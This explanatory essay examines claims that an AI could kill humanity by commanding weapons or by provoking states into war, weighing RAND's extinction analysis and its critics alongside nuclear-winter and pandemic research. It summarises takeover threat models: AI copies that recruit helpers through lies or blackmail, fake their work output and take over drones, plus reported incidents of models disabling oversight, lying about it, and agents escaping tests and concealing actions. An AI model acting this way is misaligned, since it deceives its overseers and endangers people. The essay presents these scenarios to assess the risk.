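# Could an AI Turn Weapons, or People, Against Humanity? The Arguments and Their Critics

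## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing programs, translating or planning. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could one day escape human control and kill everyone. Many of them don't specify how. A narrower claim is that it could do this with weapons, and this claim comes in two forms.

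In the first form, the AI system gains command of existing weapons, or gets new ones built, and uses them against people. In the second form, it deceives, persuades or provokes people, perhaps the leaders of states with large arsenals, into using their weapons against one another.

A program running in a data centre has no body, so anyone who thinks it could kill people has to explain how. One explanation is that it could command weapons, and the other is that it could set people against one another. The two could overlap, since a system might persuade an engineer to connect it to a military network and only then be able to command weapons. But they need different evidence, because the first is mostly a question of computer security and how far armed forces automate, while the second is a question of psychology, politics and how wars start.

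### The terms

The AI system in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, meaning one that outperforms the best humans, or large groups of them, at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every chess player does not qualify, and neither would one that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not negotiate. The comparison with groups matters because weapons belong to institutions, so a system that tried to seize or misdirect them would usually face a general staff or an intelligence agency rather than a single officer.

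Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 experts survey the science, counts a system as out of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, uses a slightly broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

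Takeover goes further than loss of control, because it means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains decisive power over humanity, whether or not anyone dies. A program that had copied itself onto servers around the world, and that nobody could delete, would be out of control, but it might have no more power over humanity than a persistent computer virus.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot's help with a weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides the feared paths to catastrophe into people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. The manipulation claim belongs with loss of control, even though human beings give the orders and pull the triggers. A president who orders a strike because an AI system has forged evidence of an attack has not misused AI, and may not know that any AI was involved. Some cases could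 begin as misuse and end as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less of it.

People also use "doom" for several different endings:

- **Human extinction** is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed everyone on every continent, and also the crews of submarines and the staff of polar stations, would be extinction.
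- **A catastrophe with survivors** can be almost unimaginably large. If a nuclear war killed several billion people and left a few hundred million alive, it would be the worst event in history, but the survivors could have children and rebuild.
- **Loss of control** need not kill anyone. Suppose an AI system ran the world's power stations, banks and police, and nobody could switch it off or change what it did. Humanity would have lost control with its whole population alive.

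The distinction matters because an argument for one outcome is often offered as an argument for another. If an AI system could start a nuclear war, it could cause a catastrophe, but the claim that it could cause extinction needs a further argument about what would happen to the survivors. Loss of control could be as permanent as extinction, which is why many researchers fear it even if no one dies.

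### How the idea developed

The worry is about as old as computing. Bengio and colleagues name Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of the field, among those who raised it. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

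The modern argument owes most to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. His best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning everything within reach into them. It would do this to people too, without malice, because they are made of matter it can use. Bostrom also listed hacking and "social manipulation" among the skills that would make a system dangerous, and considered that a superintelligence might gain power by hijacking political processes or breaking into human-built weapon systems. The book therefore outlines both forms of the weapons claim, though Bostrom thought a superintelligence might find it faster to build its own technology.

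Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, objects in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. He argues that covering the planet in factories would require planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. This is a good objection if the machine has to work openly and through ordinary channels. It has less force against the weapons claims, because an arsenal is power that somebody has already assembled, and a manipulative system would try to win over the people who resist in Walsh's example. The objection then becomes a question of whether the system could gain access to the arsenal, or to the people, in the first place.

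Also in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article on AI for the *Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a technology "out-manipulating human leaders, and developing weapons we cannot even understand". The phrase presented manipulation and weapons together to a wide readership, and people have repeated it ever since. But it was one line in a short article, and the four did not explain how the manipulation would work or what the leaders would do as a result.

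In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. As a result, it doesn't explain how extinction would come about, and signatories may have had weapons, manipulation or something else in mind.

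### September 2026

Concern had been growing inside the AI companies for months before it reached a mass audience. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a post on X. Tom's Hardware reproduced the post in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our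 lives". He added that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives voice more fear in private than to the press.

What set this resignation apart from earlier ones was that senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed with it in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) collected the replies. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within a decade, and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes",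 and that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. By the afternoon of 10 September more than 150 million people had seen Coxon's post, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune. (Strictly, the count is of views, and one person can account for several.)

Critics answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. The charge is weak against Coxon personally, because he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, so that defence does not cover them. But they see models that the public has not seen, and telling people that a product may kill them, and that its maker has no plan, would be an odd way to sell it.

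Even if all three were sincere, their posts are direct evidence only of what insiders believe, and indirect evidence of what AI could do. They said little about how it would happen. Coxon came closest, predicting systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Forlini complained that Coxon had also left out what anyone should do about it. Some who share the fear think nobody can know how it would happen. Walsh, in the same article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, describes their reasoning that predicting what a superintelligence would do takes a superintelligence, and that asking a human is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. That may be right, but nobody can check it. The two weapons claims are easier to check because they depend on observable facts about arsenals, armies and human gullibility.

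### What AI systems can do in December 2026

No superintelligence exists, but AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, have improved quickly. The non-profit evaluator METR grades tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer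 can check the answers. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Real workplaces are also messier than test suites. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares projections from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs inside those companies. At a success rate of 80%, Naam found that the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

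The weakness in judgment matters here because outwitting a general staff seems to be more a judgment task than a coding task. That weakness may not last, since AI now speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an earlier METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

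Bengio and colleagues considered the risk of AI systems escaping human control and judged in February 2026 that present systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They reported that agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their own progress. Models also could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, which a system would need to copy itself and survive a shutdown. In worrying laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. An escape would require combining many such skills over a long period in the real world.

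That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and part of it is now out of date. Agents could then reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour. If task lengths have kept growing at roughly the rate in METR's original chart, the objection that agents cannot sustain long work is now weaker. That would not undermine the other reasons, because being able to finish a long software task does not mean an agent can hide from people trying to switch it off.

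In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in its first brief, released on 21 September. It found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. People did stop the agents, so nobody lost control under the stricter definition, which requires that recovery be extremely costly or impossible. There is more doubt about today's systems under the panel's own definition, because the panel found that stopping this one incident is no guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents even now. The panel did not predict a severe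 loss of control, and breaking into a software company is far from commanding an arsenal or starting a war.

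## How is the argument built, and which assumptions carry the weight?

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its authors, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, started from the end point, every human being dead, and asked what an AI system would need in order to get there. As Vermeer recalls in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They then tried to refute it with nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. (They came away thinking that nuclear weapons would leave survivors, and less sure about the other two.)

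They identified four requirements, and Vermeer writes that an AI system without all four would fail. These concern the AI system, so the argument also needs a premise about the weapons. In full, it runs:

1. An AI system has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It gains control of the physical systems that would do the killing, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping it, and can hide what it is doing for long enough to finish.
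4. It can carry on without the people who maintain it.
5. The means it controls can kill everyone, including people who hide or who live far from anywhere.

This argument is conjunctive, meaning it succeeds only if all its premises are true, so a sceptic needs to refute only one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also built a conjunctive argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but it ends with humanity permanently disempowered. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it, AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and some of them seek power in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Carlsmith doesn't need to assume a weapon that could kill everyone, even in the most remote villages, because people can be disempowered and still be alive.

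### Does anyone have to intend it?

The RAND team asked whether an AI system that was trying to kill everyone could succeed, but not whether one would try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think an AI system could kill everyone even if that were not its goal, much as Bostrom's paperclip machine would. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

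Dropping the objective of killing everyone makes other premises harder to satisfy, though. To kill everyone as a side effect, an AI system would have to strip or cover most of the planet, and a system able to do that would already have taken over industry and stopped needing people. The side-effect version also does little to support the claims about weapons, since nobody launches missiles as a by-product of making something else. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that extinction by the three means they studied was implausible unless somebody was seeking it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). An AI system could still meet that condition by seeking extinction as a step towards some other goal.

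The intention need not belong to the AI system, either. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by who, if anyone, means to kill. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They have five categories and tell a story for each:

- Nobody intends it. Robots take over first the economy and then politics. Farmland goes under solar panels because that pays better, and people starve.
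- States intend it. Governments hand their borders to drone fleets with "red lines" written into the software. One violation triggers an automatic reply that crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a world war.
- Institutions intend it. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen while keeping the vaccine as a bargaining chip.
- Individuals intend it. Terrorists who want humanity dead rehearse with AI systems in simulated worlds until they have worked out every problem.
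- The AI system intends it. A social media system bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a more general AI system for it. The two systems seize the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that runs without people, and then use the survivors as raw material.

Every possible omnicide fits at least one category. Where it fits several, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the earliest.

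An intention to kill some people is enough for them, as in the legal doctrine that someone who aims at one person and kills another is still a murderer. So the leaders in the second story count as intending omnicide, although they only wanted to beat their enemies. This doesn't contradict RAND, because the war in that story kills "almost all" humans and the company's pathogen kills "most", so both leave survivors. Only the fifth story goes on to deal with the survivors, and by then its AI systems meet all of RAND's requirements.

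The manipulation claim fits the taxonomy awkwardly. Suppose an AI system tricks two nuclear powers into war. The leaders intend to kill, and states come before AI in the taxonomy's order, so it classifies the war as omnicide by states and leaves out the AI system that started it. Critch and Tsimerman say each category needs its own preventive measures, but this case would need two sets, one for the states and one for the AI system.

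### Control, persuasion and self-sufficiency

The two weapons claims depend on different assumptions. A system that commands weapons itself must first get control of them, and it needs persuasion mainly to gain access and stay hidden. A system that sets states against each other doesn't have to control any missiles, because officers on both sides already do, so it depends almost entirely on persuasion. But it also gives up control over what happens next. Wars usually stop when one side gives in or both are exhausted, and the soldiers have no reason to look for survivors in neutral countries.

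Vermeer argues that even after society began to collapse, an AI system would have to take further action to kill the survivors, while the people who run the power stations and repair the data centres were dying. It would therefore need to be self-sustaining, with control of enough robots, factories, mines and power to keep running and growing without human labour. Of the five premises, this self-sufficiency looks the furthest from anything that exists today. It also conflicts with the need for secrecy, since an economy of robots is hard to hide. An AI system would not need to hide the robots if people built them for profit.

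The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replied that RAND had the order wrong, because an AI system could take control first and then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory argues that conquerors rarely kill everybody and instead show enough strength to make the rest give up. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would confine itself to the three technologies RAND studied.

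RAND has no good answer to that last question, since nobody can rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of. The Rotterdam comparison is weaker. The German army had been fighting its way into the Netherlands for four days before the bombing, and the Dutch surrendered to an enemy they expected to live under. People who knew the victor meant to kill them all would have little reason to stop fighting, so the AI system would have to deceive them about its aims. Still, the Observatory is right that takeover needs far fewer deaths than extinction, and that control over people and factories would make self-sufficiency easier to reach afterwards.

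### Any one route would do

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to judge the danger by the methods people can imagine. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book, uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. They argue that as an AI system gets smarter, it likewise becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for, even though its actions become harder to predict.

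This argument is disjunctive, meaning it succeeds if any one of several routes works. If there are ten routes and RAND shows that three are very difficult, seven remain, and the AI system may know of others. The book's title sounds certain, but elsewhere in the supplement the authors say they did not intend it as complete certainty. They do think such an AI system would be overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive.

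Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he supposes that a company builds an AI system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by the estimates he uses, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more machines, and might soon number in the billions.

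People could switch the machines off, so Karnofsky lists ways the copies might protect themselves. They might use promises, lies or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would rent servers in their own names. They might fake their output so that a company believed its AI systems were working hard for it. Armed forces might already have put the copies in charge of drones. The copies could also combine these methods, and he doesn't claim to know which they would use.

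But Karnofsky's argument also has a conjunctive part. All his routes start from the explicit supposition that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. His full argument therefore requires that AI systems have this aim, that they coordinate, that there are enough of them, and that at least one of the routes works. It depends heavily on coordination, because AI systems in the hands of rival companies and governments might otherwise keep each other in check. Karnofsky is right that this balance would not help if the systems sided with each other against people, but his argument then requires them to do so. The defeat he describes includes extinction, but also everyone being enslaved or forcibly contained.

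Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. A reviewer makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument. The reviewer grants that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but thinks the book leaves important assumptions unstated and undefended. One is that nobody can build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that.

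The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws the lesson from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". A competent club player will usually beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen and both rooks. An AI system with no weapons, factories or legal rights would also start at a handicap against eight billion people who have all of these. Nobody knows how large a handicap superintelligence could overcome, so the weapons claims still depend on the questions of control and self-sufficiency.

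### What a scenario can show

People who hear a disjunctive argument tend to ask "but how?", and Critch and Tsimerman wrote their five stories to answer that question. Yudkowsky and Soares did the same in the second part of their book, in which a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a third example, *AI 2027*, in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman describe it as an attempt to predict the next few years of AI development in detail. It reaches a decision point near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not go extinct.

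A scenario can refute a claim of impossibility. RAND's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a conclusive route to extinction, so one sound description would refute it. Scenario writers also have to commit to a specific claim at every step, which lets a reader point to the step that looks wrong.

A story can't show that its outcome is likely, and adding detail can't make it more probable, because a combination of events is never more probable than any one of them. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, written while Joe Biden was president, gives the example that Kamala Harris becoming president was at least as likely as Biden losing office and Harris then becoming president, since the second is only one way for the first to happen. Yet the longer version can feel more believable because it includes a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their *Resources for Part II* that their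 story isn't a prediction and that a few plausible-looking choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely, but they argue that many paths lead to the same outcome.

That defence works for some details. In Critch and Tsimerman's fifth story, companies are selling AI systems that outperform people in all essential economic work by late 2026. Companies aren't selling such systems, but that doesn't weaken the taxonomy. The defence doesn't work for a step that every path has to include. If no AI system could survive the death of its maintainers, the story would still fail after a change to the company's name or the choice of weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore ask for separate evidence at each step in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They point out that showing how a failure could spread is much easier than showing that humanity could never recover from it.

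### Do the premises stand or fall together?

Simple arithmetic shows why careful people disagree so much. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates, and the four premises stand for RAND's four requirements. Two premises are independent if learning that one is true would not change how likely the other is.

| Illustrative assumption | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
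| Four independent premises, each 30% likely | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Four independent premises, each 80% likely | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 41% |
| One premise 30% likely and, once it holds, each of the others 90% likely | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 22% |
| Ten independent routes, each 5% likely to work | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |

The calculation still has to include the probability that the weapons can kill everyone. A probability of 50% would halve each of the first three results.

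Moving from 30% to 80% multiplies the answer by fifty, so the result depends heavily on a guess. A person could reach the 22% while still thinking that each premise, taken alone, had only a 30% chance. Suppose you learned that an AI system had broken through every defence around a country's missiles. It would have to be extraordinarily capable, so you would probably raise your estimate of its ability to fool people and run factories. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first premise by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. Using 30% every time assumes that the truth of the earlier premises doesn't change the chance of the later ones.

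Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a well-known example of how reasoning in stages can go wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most an even chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump also never had to fight the last stage, a contested convention, because he had already won enough delegates. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason in stages.

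That criticism goes too far. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier premises, and one surprising nomination can't show that splitting a forecast into stages always misleads. Carlsmith used the method while warning that people may treat premises as less connected than they are, and that reluctance to give very high probabilities lowers the result further with each added premise. He also considered his result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

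*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of routes can mislead in the opposite direction. If someone slightly overestimates the probability of each route and lists enough of them, almost anything looks likely. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one happens, but at 1% each they give less than 10%, and hardly anyone can tell a 5% route from a 1% route by thinking about it. People seldom do this calculation, and instead call the case disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

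The routes may also share a weak point. Suppose all ten require an AI system to go unnoticed for years, that it has a 10% chance of managing this, and that each route then works half the time. Each route still has a 5% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is just under 10%, compared with 40% if the routes were independent, because nine times out of ten the system is noticed and they all fail. Whole arguments can also share an assumption. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has eleven, but several assume that AI systems will be more capable than people, so they are not eleven separate reasons to worry.

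The conjunctive argument is therefore stronger when its premises are connected, while connections between routes weaken the disjunctive one. Anyone who treats the premises as closely linked and the routes as independent makes the more alarming assumption both times, and needs a reason for each. Connections can also weaken safeguards. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through one in a thousand, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that checks which rely on the same model, data or mistaken assumption may fail together. In the worst case, these three would let through one in ten.

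The argument that a superintelligence could break into computers and influence people is fairly good, because these are largely intellectual tasks, at which it would by definition excel. The assumption that it would want to kill everyone needs separate support, because being able to do so is not a reason to want to. To survive without people, it would need mines and power stations as well as intelligence, and to kill everyone, it would have to reach even those on remote islands, however intelligent it was. The usual answer, which Karnofsky recounts from Bostrom, is that a superintelligence could invent cheap new weapons that overpower human armies. Until it had its own robots, though, it would have to persuade people to build those weapons.

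## Could any weapon kill everyone?

RAND's team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. Three failed attempts to find such a scenario would make the hypothesis more believable but would not prove it.

The team made assumptions that favored the AI system. In the nuclear case, they assumed it could already launch every weapon, so whether the weapons would reach everybody became a question of physics and geography. Sienicki and Sienicki set a similar test for any extinction argument. They say it must explain why people would fail to interrupt the harm, survive it, and adapt to what followed.

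### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. In Scientific American, Vermeer gives three reasons why firing all of them would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too scattered to target directly. The warheads could not contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Even if an AI system aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would throw up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

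The asteroid is a poor benchmark. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, reports that scholars disagree about whether anyone would survive another ten-kilometre asteroid. A nuclear war could be much milder than that and still be terrible, so the comparison settles little by itself. Research on climate and famine gives a better idea of how many people would survive a nuclear war.

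That research is about nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities would cause. The effect depends heavily on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, spreading around the world and blocking sunlight, so crops fail in countries that had no part in the war.

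The best-known estimate of the famine, published in *Nature Food* in 2022, comes from a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. According to CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), the team estimated the soot from six possible wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its NATO allies. They used a climate model to predict how the soot would change the weather, and from that estimated each country's harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, along with changes to pasture and fisheries. The table combines CU Boulder's figures for food production with the death tolls that CBS News reported for the smallest and largest wars.

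| | Smallest war (India and Pakistan) | Largest war (US, allies and Russia) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | about 100 | 4,400 |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| People killed directly | 27 million | 360 million |
| People killed by famine | 255 million | more than 5 billion |
| Fall in calories produced worldwide | 7% | about 90% |

In both wars, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the weapons do. The death tolls assume that international trade in food stops and that survivors get just enough food to live on. Feeding people the crops that now go to livestock and wasting less food would help very little after the largest war.

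More than three-quarters of humanity would be starving within two years of that war, which implies survivors on the order of a billion. That number would fall further, because harvests would be at their worst in the third and fourth years, which the famine figures don't cover. But a tenth of today's calories could feed hundreds of millions of people if it reached them. Starvation would be lightest in countries such as Argentina and Australia, far from the likely targets.

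Xia's model leaves out some things that would worsen the famine and others that could ease it. It ignores damage to crops from the extra ultraviolet light that would get through a depleted ozone layer. The direct effect of that light on people looks small by comparison. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates about 17,000 additional skin-cancer deaths over a century after the largest war, and only about 1,100 after allowing for how many people would already have starved. Xia's model also ignores that farmers could change what they plant. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand might feed itself through a nuclear winter on frost-tolerant crops such as carrots and sugar beet. It's a simple model built on Xia's uncertain estimates, but it accounts for farmers adapting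 to the cold, which is how isolated countries would survive.

The US Congress wanted an independent view of this research. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by a National Academies committee of scientists, describes four plausible wars, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest uses fewer than half as many weapons as Xia's. The committee assumed that a country would fire only about half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others, and it placed every war in the Northern Hemisphere. It did no modelling of its own, gave no death toll and left out radioactive fallout. Its main conclusion was that nobody can yet predict precisely how a particular nuclear war would affect society, because too little is known about how modern cities burn and how people would behave, and the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the harvest.

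The committee's assumptions fit a war between states, even one that an AI system had tricked them into, because the generals would still be following their own plans. They don't fit an attack by an AI system that controlled the launchers itself, since it would have no reason to hold back half the warheads or spare the Southern Hemisphere. The survivors in Xia's model live largely because nobody is aiming at them. For an attack like this, RAND is right to assume that every warhead is launched, and the reason to expect survivors is that there are so many people, living in so many places.

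Scientists also dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces a split dating from the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while researchers at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it. Nearly all agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get that high. A 2019 study by Jon Reisner of Los Alamos and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their scepticism, though he grants that their critics have never been politically neutral either and that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

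Neither estimate in this dispute comes close to human extinction. Billions of people would probably survive a large nuclear war if Reisner is right, and perhaps a billion would if Xia is right.

The survivors would still be in danger. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, RAND concedes that the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable surviving population, because survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it to cripple humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

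How much this adds depends on what the next catastrophe is. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. The estimate is based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives. For nearly all of that time there were far fewer people than even Xia's worst case would leave, and they had much simpler tools. So a natural disaster would probably not kill all the survivors. The comparison makes their chances look somewhat better than they are, since early humans knew how to live without shops and electricity. An AI system that was still working, and still trying to kill them, would also be a much greater threat than a natural disaster.

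### Engineered disease

A bomb kills only the people near it, while a disease, once released, spreads from person to person on its own. That makes disease a more plausible route to extinction, and RAND's researchers treat it as one. They could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but they would not rule it out.

A disease could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only about 8,000, the disease would have to kill 99.9999%. Nothing in history comes near this. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. The epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, over generations and alongside conquest, and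 descendants of the survivors live there today.

But history is a poor guide to what somebody might design. Vermeer's team concluded that designers could probably make a disease that kills close to 100% of the people it infects, and that an AI system could help it spread quickly around the world. They didn't call this a conclusive threat because some communities would cut themselves off and the disease would never reach them.

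Isolation has worked before. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbours to infected ships, and the islands recorded no influenza deaths, while nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation works only if the warning arrives before the disease, so a pathogen that spread unnoticed would reach many communities before they could shut their borders. But some islands, research stations and forest peoples have so little contact with outsiders that they are nearly isolated already. To kill them, the AI system would need robots or human helpers to go and find them.

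Expert estimates vary enormously. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though possible, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. (Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse as well as extinction.)

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament to calculate how likely an engineered pandemic, if one happened, would be to cause human extinction. The answers of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, imply a 0.2% chance, and those of specialists imply 3.9%. The tournament counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. Both groups therefore thought an engineered pandemic would very probably leave survivors.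 However, they made their forecasts before the AI systems of 2026 existed, and neither group had any experience of what it was forecasting.

### Heating the planet

RAND's third technology avoids the problem of finding people, because it would make the places they live uninhabitable.

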